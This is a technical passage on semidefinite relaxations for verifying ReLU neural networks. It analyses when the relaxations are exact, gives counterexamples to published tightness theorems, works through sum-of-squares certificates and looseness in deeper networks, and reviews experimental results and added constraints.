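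For $\rho<\hat y$, the boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola (a hyperboloid in more than two dimensions) with foci at the origin and at $2\hat y\,\vec e$. The relaxed problem is to find the point of the region nearest to $\hat x\,\vec e$. The relaxation is exact when that point lies on the line through $\vec e$, which is the hyperbola's main axis.

The branch crosses the axis at $\hat y-\rho$, the true answer, and bends around $\hat x\,\vec e$. If $\hat x$ is close to the crossing point, then the crossing point is the nearest point on the branch. If $\hat x$ is far away, the sides of the branch are nearer. The changeover comes when the distance $\hat y-\rho-\hat x$ equals the branch's radius of curvature at the crossing point, which is $(\hat y^2-\rho^2)/\rho$. The relaxation is therefore exact for $\rho<\hat y$ if and only if

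$$\hat y-\hat x\ \le\ \frac{\hat y^2}{\rho}.$$

In the example, the radius of curvature is about 0.583 and the distance is 1.25, so the condition fails. The nearest point has component −1/8 along $\vec e$ and about 0.740 perpendicular to it, so its distance from $-\vec e$ is $\sqrt{(7/8)^2+0.546875}=\sqrt{1.3125}\approx 1.146$. The corresponding lifted output is $7/24\approx 0.29$, although a ReLU maps −1/8 to zero.

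The remaining case is $\rho\ge|\hat y|$, where an output of zero is acceptable and the relaxation is always exact. For $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat y=1$, the relaxation is loose only when $\rho$ lies strictly between ½ and 1:

| $\rho$ | True distance | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

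The error is largest just below $\rho=1$. At that point the true distance drops from 1 to 0, because the original input becomes acceptable, while the relaxed distance $\sqrt{3(1-\rho^2)}$ falls to zero continuously. (Zhang's theorem counts $\rho=\tfrac12$ as loose, but the crossing point is still the only nearest point there, so the inequality does not need to be strict.)

### Zhang's condition for a whole layer

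With several neurons, the problem is to minimise $\|v-\hat v\|$ subject to $\|\max(0,Wv)-\hat y\|\le\rho$. If $\hat v$ itself meets the constraint, the distance is zero and the relaxation is exact. Otherwise Zhang proved that it is exact whenever

$$\rho<\frac{\hat y_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad \max_i\,|(W\hat v-\hat y)_i|<\frac{\hat y_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty.$$

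Here $\hat y_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target, $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum of absolute values. The number $\kappa$ is at least 1 and is large when the neurons' weight vectors are close to linearly dependent. The inverse exists only if these vectors are linearly independent, so the theorem does not apply to a layer with more neurons than inputs.

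Since $\kappa\ge1$, the condition also makes the tolerance $\rho$ less than a quarter of the smallest target output. Every neuron is then active at every acceptable output, so the network is linear there and the original problem is already convex. In the cases the theorem covers, ordinary convex optimisation would therefore also find the relaxation's answer.

The proof divides the tolerance among the neurons. Each neuron then contributes a hyperboloid, and the proof must project the input vectors onto the intersection of these hyperboloids. With several quadratic constraints the S-procedure is lossy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the single neuron above, $\kappa=1$ and the theorem guarantees exactness for $\rho<\tfrac14$, while the true limit is $\tfrac12$.

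### Bounding one neuron's output

Verification usually means fixing the input set and finding how large the output can become. Zhang's problem includes this as a limiting case. Outputs of at least $h$ form a half-line, which is a ball of infinite radius. Setting $\hat y=h+\rho$ and letting the radius $\rho$ go to infinity turns the hyperbola into a parabola, and the condition for exactness becomes $\hat x\ge-h$.

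Now let the pre-activation range over $[l,u]$ with $u>0$, so that the true largest output is $u$. The centre of the interval is $(l+u)/2$. The relaxation is exact if it cannot reach the output $u$ without moving the full distance from the centre to the end of the interval. By the condition just derived, this requires $(l+u)/2\ge-u$, or

$$l\ \ge\ -3u.$$

The lifted set's upper edge, $y_{\max}(x)=\tfrac12\bigl(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\bigr)$, confirms this. It is concave and has slope $(3u+l)/(4u)$ at $x=u$. If the slope is not negative, the largest value is at $x=u$ and equals $u$. If it is negative, the largest value lies further left and equals

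$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{8\,|l+u|}.$$

On $[-5,1]$ this is 36/32 = 1.125, at $x=\tfrac14$, instead of the true maximum of 1. On $[-10,1]$ it is about 1.68, and for very negative $l$ it grows roughly like $|l|/8$. The error disappears if the verifier adds the constraint $y\le u$, which interval arithmetic provides, so the example is more useful for testing theorems than as a warning about practical verifiers.

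The same condition applies to a neuron with many inputs in a box or a ball, if $l$ and $u$ are the ends of its pre-activation range. In both cases the relaxation confines $\vec x$ to a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)\,\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$.

The objective matters too. For an unstable neuron and the objective $y-ax$, comparing slopes at both ends of the interval shows that the relaxation is loose exactly when

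$$\frac{3u+l}{4u}\ <\ a\ <\ \frac{u-l}{4|l|}.$$

On $[-1,3]$ this range runs from 2/3 to 1 and includes the value 0.75 from the earlier example. The range is empty only when $l=-u$, so the relaxation is exact for every linear objective only on symmetric intervals.

Azuma and colleagues proved that the relaxation gives exact bounds on $y$ alone if the centre of the pre-activation interval is not negative. This condition, $l\ge-u$, excludes the interval $[-2,1]$, although the relaxation is exact there too. They extended the result to a box input in which each neuron has its own input, so that the problem splits into single neurons. The statement of the extension omits the condition on the centres, but the proof uses it. Some such condition is necessary because the relaxation is not exact for a neuron on $[-5,1]$.

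### Is a ball-shaped input set enough?

Azuma and colleagues make their boldest claim about a single hidden layer with arbitrary weights and a ball as its input set. Their theorem is that the lifted problem always has a rank-one solution, and in their conclusion they call the relaxation tight "without any assumptions".

An earlier example makes this plausible. The relaxation had a gap of 0.414 for the sum $\max(0,v_1+v_2)+\max(0,v_1-v_2)$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$. On the unit disc, the same calculation bounds the sum by $v_1+1\le2$, and the input $(1,0)$ reaches 2, so the relaxation is exact there.

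But an interval is a one-dimensional ball, so the neuron on $[-5,1]$ contradicts the theorem. Excluding such lopsided intervals would not make the theorem true, because a symmetric example with six neurons also contradicts it.

Let $w_1,w_2,w_3$ be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120° to one another. For each of them, take the two neurons $\max(0,w_i\cdot v)$ and $\max(0,-w_i\cdot v)$, with $v$ in the unit disc. Each pair adds up to $|w_i\cdot v|$, so the sum of all six outputs is

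$$|w_1\cdot v|+|w_2\cdot v|+|w_3\cdot v|.$$

The vectors $w_i$ sum to zero, so the three numbers $w_i\cdot v$ do too. The largest absolute value among them therefore equals the sum of the other two, and all three absolute values add up to twice the largest. This total reaches its maximum of 2 at the input $v=w_1$.

In the relaxation, let $\vec x_i$ be the vector that stands for $w_i\cdot v$. The two outputs in a pair are at most $(x_i+\|\vec x_i\|)/2$ and $(-x_i+\|\vec x_i\|)/2$, so together they are at most $\|\vec x_i\|$. Because of the 120° angles,

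$$\sum_i\|\vec x_i\|^2\ =\ \tfrac32\bigl(\|\vec v_1\|^2+\|\vec v_2\|^2\bigr)\ \le\ \tfrac32.$$

Three numbers whose squares add up to at most 3/2 have the largest sum when each equals $1/\sqrt2$. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most $3/\sqrt2\approx2.121$.

No real input makes the three values $|w_i\cdot v|$ equal, because no direction in the plane forms the same angle with all three lines. The lifted problem has more room. Let $\vec f_1$ and $\vec f_2$ be unit vectors perpendicular to $\vec e$ and to each other, and set $\vec v_1=\vec f_1/\sqrt2$ and $\vec v_2=\vec f_2/\sqrt2$. Let $\vec p_i$ be the unit vector whose coordinates along $\vec f_1$ and $\vec f_2$ are those of $w_i$. The pre-activation vectors are then $\pm\vec p_i/\sqrt2$, and the outputs can be

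$$\vec y_i^{\,\pm}=\frac{\vec e\pm\vec p_i}{2\sqrt2}.$$

Each output vector has component $1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.354$ along $\vec e$, while each pre-activation vector has component zero. The output vector's squared length and its dot product with the pre-activation vector are both ¼, as the ReLU condition requires. The six output components add up to $3/\sqrt2\approx2.121$, which equals the bound.

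The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound of 3. Every pre-activation lies in $[-1,1]$, so each triangle allows an output of ½ at $v=0$.

The constraints that couple pairs of neurons do not help here. Write $\vec z=\vec y-\vec x$, and let $\vec p$ and $\vec q$ be the directions of any two of the six neurons. The coupling constraint is equivalent to $\vec y_p\cdot\vec z_q+\vec y_q\cdot\vec z_p\ge0$. In this example

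$$\vec y_p\cdot\vec z_q=\frac{1-\vec p\cdot\vec q}{8},\qquad \vec y_p\cdot\vec y_q=\vec z_p\cdot\vec z_q=\frac{1+\vec p\cdot\vec q}{8}.$$

None of these products can be negative, because $\vec p$ and $\vec q$ have length 1. The vectors satisfy the coupling constraints and the stronger requirement that all these products be nonnegative. They also satisfy the triangle's upper bound, since 0.354 is below ½. Adding all these constraints leaves the bound at 2.121.

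### Where the proof fails

In their proof, Azuma and colleagues first fix the output vectors and look for the input vectors closest to the centre of the ball. Each of these is a weighted combination of $\vec e$ and the output vectors, with weights that depend on the outputs. They then replace every output vector with its projection onto $\vec e$. If the weights stay the same, this does not move the inputs further from the centre, so the projected solution is still allowed and has the same objective value.

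But the outputs have changed, so the weights have too. Lemma 5.5 assumes constant weights, yet the proof of the main theorem applies it to weights that are functions of the outputs.

The neuron on $[-5,1]$ illustrates this. Its input ball has centre −2 and radius 3. At the lifted optimum, $\vec x=-2\vec e+2\vec y$, and $\vec y$ has component 1.125 along $\vec e$. Projecting $\vec y$ onto $\vec e$ while keeping the weight 2 gives an input of 0.25, which is 2.25 from the centre and therefore inside the ball. But the ReLU outputs 1.125 only when its input is 1.125, which is 3.125 from the centre and outside the ball.

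The error appears in the April 2025 preprint. A journal version, *Verifying robustness of neural networks with tight semidefinite relaxations*, followed in 2026. Because the counterexamples contradict the theorem's conclusion, any corrected version must add an assumption, not just improve the proof. A July 2026 follow-up, *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), still lists the ball case among the established results and mentions no correction, although its own argument uses the ball case only for single neurons.

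### Polynomial multipliers

The follow-up studies a stronger kind of certificate. In the S-procedure the multipliers are numbers, while in a sum-of-squares relaxation they may be polynomials. To prove that an objective never exceeds $\gamma$, the verifier looks for an identity

$$\gamma-\text{objective}\ =\ \sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_i\,g_i+\sum_j\tau_j\,h_j.$$

The known constraints are $g_i\ge0$ and $h_j=0$, such as $y\ge0$ and $y(y-x)=0$ for a ReLU. Each $\sigma_i$ must be a sum of squares of polynomials, and each $\tau_j$ can be any polynomial. At relaxation order $\omega$, no term may have degree above $2\omega$. A semidefinite program can search for such an identity. For a box input, the bounds converge to the true value as $\omega$ increases.

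Order 2 is enough to repair the bound for the neuron on $[-5,1]$:

$$1-y\ =\ (1-y)^2+y\,(1-y)^2+y^2(1-x)+y\cdot y(x-y).$$

The last term is zero on the graph of the ReLU and the others are nonnegative when $x\le1$. This proves $y\le1$ however negative $l$ is. A similar identity proves the upper edge of the triangle. With $z=y-x$, it reads

$$\begin{aligned}x+5-6y\ =\ &5\bigl(1-y-\tfrac z5\bigr)^2+5y(1-y)^2+5y^2(1-x)\\&+\tfrac1{25}z(5-z)^2+\tfrac1{25}z^2(x+5)-yz\bigl(2+5y+\tfrac z{25}\bigr).\end{aligned}$$

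The triangle's other two edges are already ReLU constraints. The order-2 relaxation is therefore exact for every linear objective in $x$ and $y$ on this interval, and rescaling the coefficients gives the same result for any other interval.

Order 2 needs a much larger matrix, with a row for every product of up to two variables. For 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the matrix grows from 1,285 rows to 826,255. Azuma and colleagues avoid this by splitting the network into small blocks with a separate certificate for each.

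### The theorem of July 2026

The theorem applies to one hidden layer with a box input. After removing the stable neurons, Azuma and colleagues link two unstable neurons if both give a nonzero weight to the same input. They make four assumptions:

- Each unstable neuron has at most one link, and each neuron without a link falls under one of their earlier results for single neurons.
- The shared inputs of a linked pair affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
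- Whatever value this shared sum takes, each neuron's private inputs can still make its pre-activation positive or negative.
- The objective depends on a pair's inputs only through the shared sum and each neuron's private sum.

Under these assumptions, they state that the order-2 bound with separate blocks equals the true maximum.

When the shared sum of a linked pair is fixed at either end of its range, the two neurons vary independently, and the smallest convex set around each is a triangle. The central step is Azuma and colleagues' proof that averaging points from these two end positions gives the smallest convex set for the whole pair. Every valid linear inequality for the pair is therefore a sum of inequalities that each involve only one neuron and the shared sum. The remaining step is to find an order-2 certificate for each of these inequalities.

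The worked example has four inputs and four hidden neurons, which form one linked pair, one neuron without a link and one stable neuron. The true maximum is 6.5. For the linked pair, a solver found an order-2 certificate with a numerical error of about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. The pair's block has five variables, so its main matrix has 21 rows at order 2, compared with 6 at order 1. The gain over the ordinary relaxation seems small, because a trial set of vectors gives a relaxed value of 6.509. The exact relaxed value could be somewhat higher.

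The assumptions exclude most networks in use. In a fully connected layer, all neurons share the same inputs, so the layer can satisfy the assumptions only if it has at most one unstable neuron.

The proof also has a weak point, because it takes its single-neuron certificates from the 2025 results, which bound only a neuron's output. The new theorem needs certificates for inequalities that also involve the inputs. The identities above provide these when the inputs enter only through the pre-activation. If the inputs enter separately, the claim can fail, and the maximum network is a counterexample.

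On the unit box, that network has one unstable neuron, $y=\max(0,v_1-v_2)$, and its output, $y+v_2$, has a true maximum of 1. The network has no links, so the assumptions about pairs do not restrict it, and Azuma and colleagues list a single neuron with a box input among the settled cases. Suppose some identity proves the bound 1, and let $\sigma$ be the multiplier of $1-v_2$ in the identity. Its left side is $1-v_2-y$.

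For inputs $(1,v_2)$ with $v_2<1$, we have $y=1-v_2$, so the left side is zero and every term on the right must be zero. Since $1-v_2$ is positive, $\sigma=0$.

The left side is also zero at the inputs $(v_1,1)$ with $0<v_1<1$, where $y=0$. If $v_2$ drops slightly below 1, the left side grows at the same rate as $1-v_2$. A sum of squares that is zero at a point grows only quadratically nearby, so the other terms cannot contribute to this linear growth, and therefore $\sigma=1$.

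The two sets of inputs meet at (1, 1), where the polynomial $\sigma$ would have to equal both 0 and 1, so no order gives a certificate for the bound 1. A compactness argument shows that the best bound at each fixed order is strictly above 1, but it does not give the size of the gap.

The theorem restricts the objective for linked pairs but not for unlinked neurons. If it restricted the objective for unlinked neurons too, it would exclude the maximum network, and the identities above would then cover those neurons. For linked pairs, we would still need to prove that order 2 suffices for inequalities involving both a neuron's pre-activation and the shared sum.

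## Why is tightness lost in deeper networks?

The exactness theorems so far concern a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, Zhang proved exactness only in the trivial case where the original input already gives an acceptable output. He uses the network $\max(0,\max(0,x))$ to explain why the relaxation is usually loose in other cases. The outer ReLU never receives a negative number, so the network computes an ordinary ReLU, but adding the outer ReLU still makes the relaxation looser.

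### Two ReLUs in a row

If $y_1=\max(0,x)$ and $y_2=\max(0,y_1)$, the true maximum of $y_2-0.75x$ over the earlier interval $[-1,3]$ is still 0.75, as with one ReLU. The semidefinite bound rises from 0.875 with one ReLU to 1.125 with two, so the gap grows from 0.125 to 0.375.

Three vectors in a plane containing $\vec e$ reach this value:

| Vector | Angle to $\vec e$ | Length | Component along $\vec e$ |
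|---|---|---|---|
| $\vec x$ | 90° | √3 ≈ 1.732 | 0 |
| $\vec y_1$ | 60° | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| $\vec y_2$ | 30° | 1.299 | 1.125 |

The interval condition $\|\vec x\|^2\le 2x+3$ holds because both sides equal 3. Each output vector is at 30° to the previous vector and $\cos 30°\approx0.866$ times as long, so it is the perpendicular projection of the previous vector onto a new direction, as the condition $\vec y\cdot(\vec y-\vec x)=0$ requires. The linear conditions hold because the components are nonnegative and increase from row to row. The objective is $1.125-0.75\cdot 0=1.125$.

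No admitted vectors do better, because the following identity holds for all real $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}1.125-(y_2-0.75x)\ =\ &\tfrac3{16}(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac12\,y_1(x-y_1)+\tfrac23\,y_2(y_1-y_2)\\&+\tfrac13\bigl(y_1-\tfrac34x-\tfrac34\bigr)^2+\tfrac23\bigl(y_2-\tfrac12y_1-\tfrac34\bigr)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The first line contains the interval constraint and the two ReLU constraints with their multipliers, and the second line is a sum of squares. This is an S-procedure certificate for the bound 1.125.

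### The rule for a longer chain

The same reasoning applies to a chain of $L$ ReLUs. Let $\vec x$ have length $r$ and angle $\theta$ to $\vec e$. Each ReLU can rotate its input vector by any angle $\alpha$, but doing so multiplies the vector's length by $\cos\alpha$. After $L$ rotations the length is $r\cos\alpha_1\cdots\cos\alpha_L$, and the component along $\vec e$ is this length times the cosine of the remaining angle between the vector and $\vec e$.

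The $L+1$ angles must add up to at least $\theta$. For a given sum, the product of the cosines is largest when all the angles are equal, since the logarithm of the cosine is concave. The largest admitted output is therefore

$$r\,\cos^{L+1}\!\Bigl(\frac{\theta}{L+1}\Bigr).$$

For $L=1$ this is $r\cos^2(\theta/2)=(x+r)/2$, the formula derived earlier for a single neuron. For $L=2$ and $\theta=90°$ it is $\sqrt3\cos^3 30°=1.125$.

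A vector loses less length over many small turns than in one large turn. Polarising filters follow the same arithmetic: two crossed filters block all light, but a third filter placed between them at an intermediate angle lets some through. For angles up to 90°, the admitted output approaches the full length $r$ as the chain grows, even when the component of $\vec x$ along $\vec e$ is zero.

The formula needs one correction for large angles. The first output must have a nonnegative component, so its angle $\theta L/(L+1)$ cannot exceed 90°. Beyond that point the first output stays at 90°, and the largest admitted value becomes $r\sin\theta\,\cos^L(90°/L)$. With this correction, maximising over $x$ in $[-1,3]$ gives the following bounds on the objective:

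| ReLUs in the chain | True maximum | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.264 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.415 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.568 |
| limit | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The gap increases with every added ReLU but stays below 1, because a chain without weights cannot make a vector longer. This limit does not apply to real networks, whose weight matrices can lengthen vectors.

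### From a ball to a hyperboloid

Zhang explains the loss of tightness using the problem he studies, which is to find the input nearest to $\hat x$ whose output lies within $\rho$ of a target $\hat y$. If $\hat x$ is negative and $\hat y$ exceeds $\rho$, the true solution is $\hat y-\rho$.

Fix the vector $\vec y_1$ and look for the best $\vec x$. The ReLU condition puts $\vec x$ in a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\vec y_1$, at distance $\|\vec y_1\|$ from the origin. The distance from $\hat x\,\vec e$ to this half-space is

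$$\|\vec y_1\|+|\hat x|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\vec y_1$ and $\vec e$. Tilting $\vec y_1$ away from $\vec e$ reduces the second term. The relaxation is exact only if the extra length that the tilt requires always outweighs this saving.

With one ReLU, $\vec y_1$ is the network's output, so it must lie in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat y\,\vec e$. The ball's surface curves away from the origin, so a tilted vector must be noticeably longer to reach it. With two ReLUs, the next ReLU only has to be able to reach the ball from $\vec y_1$. Such vectors $\vec y_1$ satisfy the hyperboloid condition from the one-neuron analysis, $\|\vec y_1-2\hat y\,\vec e\|-\|\vec y_1\|\le 2\rho$. The boundary of this region curves around the origin, so a tilted vector needs little extra length to reach it. Unlike the ball, the region is also nonconvex.

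Zhang supports this with a drawing and remarks that a detailed computation confirms it. In polar coordinates the computation is short. At angle $\varphi$, the shortest allowed vector has length $(\hat y^2-\rho^2)/(\rho+\hat y\cos\varphi)$. Adding $|\hat x|\cos\varphi$ gives a convex function of $\cos\varphi$, which is smallest at $\varphi=0$ exactly when

$$|\hat x|\ \le\ \frac{\hat y(\hat y-\rho)}{\hat y+\rho}.$$

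For a single ReLU, the exactness condition from the one-neuron analysis rearranges to $|\hat x|\le\hat y(\hat y-\rho)/\rho$. The two conditions differ only in the denominator, but for small $\rho$ this makes a large difference. With $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat y=1$, one ReLU is exact for $\rho$ up to ½, while two ReLUs are loose for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

| $\rho$ | True distance | One ReLU | Two ReLUs |
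|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.890 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.686 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 | 0.211 |

### What pre-activation bounds can repair

In this example the loss is easy to undo. The output $y_1$ is never negative, so the second ReLU is stably active and the verifier can impose $y_2=y_1$. The bound on $[-1,3]$ then returns to 0.875.

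The verifier has to use the bounds in this way because adding them as an interval constraint does not help here. Since $y_1$ lies in $[0,3]$, the constraint is $y_1(3-y_1)\ge0$, which becomes $\|\vec y_1\|^2\le3y_1$ in the relaxation. The vectors in the first table already satisfy this with equality, since both sides are 2.25.

In a real network, a weight matrix separates successive ReLUs. It subtracts some outputs from others, so later pre-activations can again have either sign, and many neurons are truly unstable. Others only appear unstable because their bounds are loose. Take the earlier pair of neurons, $\max(0,v_1+v_2)$ and $\max(0,v_1-v_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, and feed their sum minus 2.5 into a third ReLU. The sum never exceeds 2, so the third neuron always outputs zero. Whether a verifier can tell depends on how it computes the pre-activation bounds:

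| Source of the bounds | Upper bound on the third pre-activation | Output the triangle program admits |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | −0.086 | 0 |
| Exact | −0.5 | 0 |

Salman and colleagues note that such errors accumulate from layer to layer. They grow fastest with interval arithmetic. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons and every weight is $\pm\sqrt{2/100}\approx\pm0.14$ with a random sign. With these weights, the mean square of the pre-activations stays about the same from layer to layer. But if the pre-activation intervals in one layer are symmetric around zero and have width $w$, those in the next have width $100\cdot0.14\cdot w/2\approx7w$.

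Wide intervals also loosen the semidefinite relaxation directly, because they let a pre-activation vector lie further from the line along $\vec e$. For a symmetric interval of width $w$, the vector can be $w/2$ away from the line at $x=0$, and the relaxation then allows an output of $w/4$ where the ReLU gives 0.

### Zhang's experiments

Zhang tested how often the relaxation finds a rank-one solution on two networks trained to recognise MNIST digits. One had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The other took full-size images and had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. He cut each network off after one, two or more layers and varied the radius $\rho$, solving 1,000 instances in each setting. Each instance sought the smallest change to one image that would bring its output within $\rho$ of another image's output, so the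 target was always reachable.

A solution counted as rank one if the largest eigenvalue of the lifted matrix was more than 1,000 times the second largest. The success rate in the convolutional network was 100% over one layer and 0% over two or more. The smaller network followed the same general pattern.

Even with one layer, the relaxation was often loose at intermediate radii. Very large radii make the problem trivial, because the original image already qualifies. In a related test, Zhang used a one-layer network with 50 neurons and chose targets that approximate an ordinary misclassification attack as $\rho$ grows. The relaxation was tight for $\rho$ from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upwards, but loose in between. The input extracted from a loose solution still caused a misclassification, so a loose relaxation can produce a usable attack.

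The 0% rate may make the relaxation look looser than it is. For the convolutional network, Zhang used a local search restricted to matrices of rank at most two, which can miss a rank-one solution. He reports that this search consistently succeeded whenever the relaxation was tight, but nothing guarantees that it will. The test is also strict, since both a useless bound and one slightly below the true distance fail it.

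### How large the gap becomes in practice

Certification can still be nearly complete for networks with two hidden layers. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) tested the MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons that Salman and colleagues had used to demonstrate the convex relaxation barrier. They limited perturbations to a Euclidean ball and solved the semidefinite relaxation with and without pre-activation bounds for the hidden layers. The table counts certified images out of 1,000. No sound verifier could certify more images than the number that survived a PGD attack.

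| Training and radius | Survived attack | Semidefinite, with bounds | Semidefinite, without bounds | Best triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 209 |
| On attacked images, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 11 |
| Ordinary, 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 728 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 37 |

A certificate only needs a positive lower bound on the margin, so the relaxation can certify 762 of 774 images here even though exact solutions are rare in Zhang's tests. The bounds on the hidden layers matter much more for the ordinary network, where they double the number of certified images at radius 0.7.

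Chiu and Zhang then compared adversarially trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without pre-activation bounds on the hidden layers, the semidefinite relaxation became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the best triangle program. With the same bounds as the triangle program, it was significantly tighter than that program at all three depths. Coupling the neurons therefore remains useful in deep networks, but it cannot replace good pre-activation bounds.

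Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, found a more abrupt change with depth in networks that classify iris flowers. They measured looseness by the trace gap, the sum of the squared distances of all the lifted vectors from the line along $\vec e$. The gap is zero exactly when the lifted matrix has rank one.

| Hidden layers | Input radius | Trace gap | Certified, plain relaxation | Certified, with added cuts |
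|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.0000005 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 31 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 (two runs) | 0.075 | 492 and 514 | 0% | 60% and 100% |

The last column comes from a method that adds further constraints, an approach the next section covers. Its results show that most of the plain relaxation's failures were false alarms. At 15 layers, the relaxation failed even though the input radius was half as large. The five-layer result shows that several layers do not always produce a gap. The trace gaps are harder to compare in size because the sum has more terms in a deeper network and grows with the square of the activations.

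Depth loosens linear relaxations more than semidefinite ones. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021) attributes this to the triangle's upper edge, which the linear program applies to each neuron independently, so errors compound quickly. In the paper's experiments on random networks with ten neurons per hidden layer, splitting the input set and bounding each part separately tightened the semidefinite bound by around 10%, even in the deeper networks. The original bounds were therefore loose by at least that amount, since splitting never takes a bound past the true value.

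Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that constraints bounding the hidden layers bring no benefit and make the semidefinite program harder to solve. This conflicts with the results of Chiu and Zhang, and with the 2018 experiments in which Raghunathan and colleagues could certify fewer than 10% of images without such constraints. The results may differ partly because Ueda and colleagues still used pre-activation bounds to remove inactive neurons beforehand. Their main depth experiment was also small, with 20 neurons per layer and images of 5 × 5 pixels.

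They also found that for networks of about ten or more layers, the semidefinite program usually has no strictly feasible point, which makes solvers unreliable. Some of the looseness measured in very deep networks, including those of Ma and Sojoudi, may therefore be numerical error rather than a property of the relaxation.

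## Which extra constraints tighten the relaxation?

The relaxation is loose because it admits lifted matrices formed by averaging points that lie off the ReLU's graph. A verifier can exclude some of these matrices by adding inequalities that every true input-output pair satisfies. If an added inequality is linear in the entries of $G$, it also holds for every average of true matrices, so the program stays convex and its bound stays sound. Researchers have tried several families of such inequalities, which differ in which matrices they exclude and how many inequalities they need.

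### Triangle cuts and layer-by-layer matrices

The simplest addition is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation,

$$y\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l),$$

with one inequality for each unstable neuron. It removes the bulge of the lifted set above the triangle, which caused the whole gap for the neuron on $[-1,3]$. In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, combined this cut with a cheaper way to write the semidefinite program.

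Each layer depends only on the one before it, so the basic relaxation has no condition on products of neurons two or more layers apart. Batten and colleagues therefore replace the single lifted matrix with smaller matrices, one for each pair of consecutive layers, and require neighbouring matrices to have the same entries for the layer they share. They proved that without the triangle cut this gives the same bound as the single matrix. For 784 pixels and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, one matrix with 1,285 rows becomes one with 885 rows and four with 201. The smaller matrices have no entries for products of neurons in non-adjacent layers, so the method can't use the constraints coupling distant layers that were very effective in the DeepSDP experiments.

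It is hard to tell how much the triangle cut itself contributes. On the attack-trained MNIST network from the 2018 experiments, with $\epsilon=0.1$, the original relaxation certified 82% of images, and the layerwise program with cuts and interval bounds certified 80%. The layerwise program cannot be looser than the original when both use the same bounds, so its lower figure is probably due to the smaller test set, 100 images instead of 1,000. It reached 91% only with bounds from symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network so that terms in the same input can cancel.

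### Products of linear inequalities

Multiplying two valid linear inequalities gives a valid quadratic one, which is linear in the entries of $G$. This is the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT).

Products can already replace the triangle cut. Write $z=y-x$ as before, and take the products $y(u-x)\ge0$ and $z(x-l)\ge0$ for an unstable neuron. With $a=y/u$ and $b=z/|l|$, and because $yz=0$, they become $a(1-a)\ge0$ and $b(1-b)\ge0$. The identity

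$$1-a-b\ =\ (1-a-b)^2+a(1-a)+b(1-b)-2ab$$

then proves $a+b\le1$, since the last term is zero. This inequality rearranges to the triangle's upper edge. On $[-1,3]$, the false matrix behind the bound of 0.875 has an average of −0.75 for $z(x+1)$, so the second product excludes it.

Products can also link different neurons. Ma and Sojoudi concluded in 2020 that RLT cuts would only increase computation time, but they considered only the product of each neuron's inequality $y\ge x$ with itself. That product is $(y-x)^2\ge0$, which the semidefinite condition already implies. Their conclusion does not extend to products of inequalities from different neurons.

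The earlier pair $y_1=\max(0,v_1+v_2)$ and $y_2=\max(0,v_1-v_2)$ on $[-1,1]^2$ shows the difference. The true maximum of $y_1+y_2$ is 2, and the relaxation gives 2.414. At the relaxed optimum, $\vec v_1=\vec e$ and $\vec v_2$ is perpendicular to it, so

$$\vec z_1\approx0.207\,\vec e-0.5\,\vec v_2,\qquad \vec z_2\approx0.207\,\vec e+0.5\,\vec v_2.$$

Their dot product is about −0.207, so the constraint $z_1z_2\ge0$ excludes this solution. The coupling constraint in DeepSDP does not exclude it, because that constraint involves only $y_1z_2$ and $y_2z_1$, which both equal 0.5 here.

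The new bound follows from an identity that holds whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are true ReLU outputs:

$$\Bigl(\frac{y_1+y_2}{2}\Bigr)^2=\ v_1^2+\tfrac13v_2^2-3\Bigl(\frac{y_1-y_2}{2}-\tfrac23v_2\Bigr)^2-z_1z_2.$$

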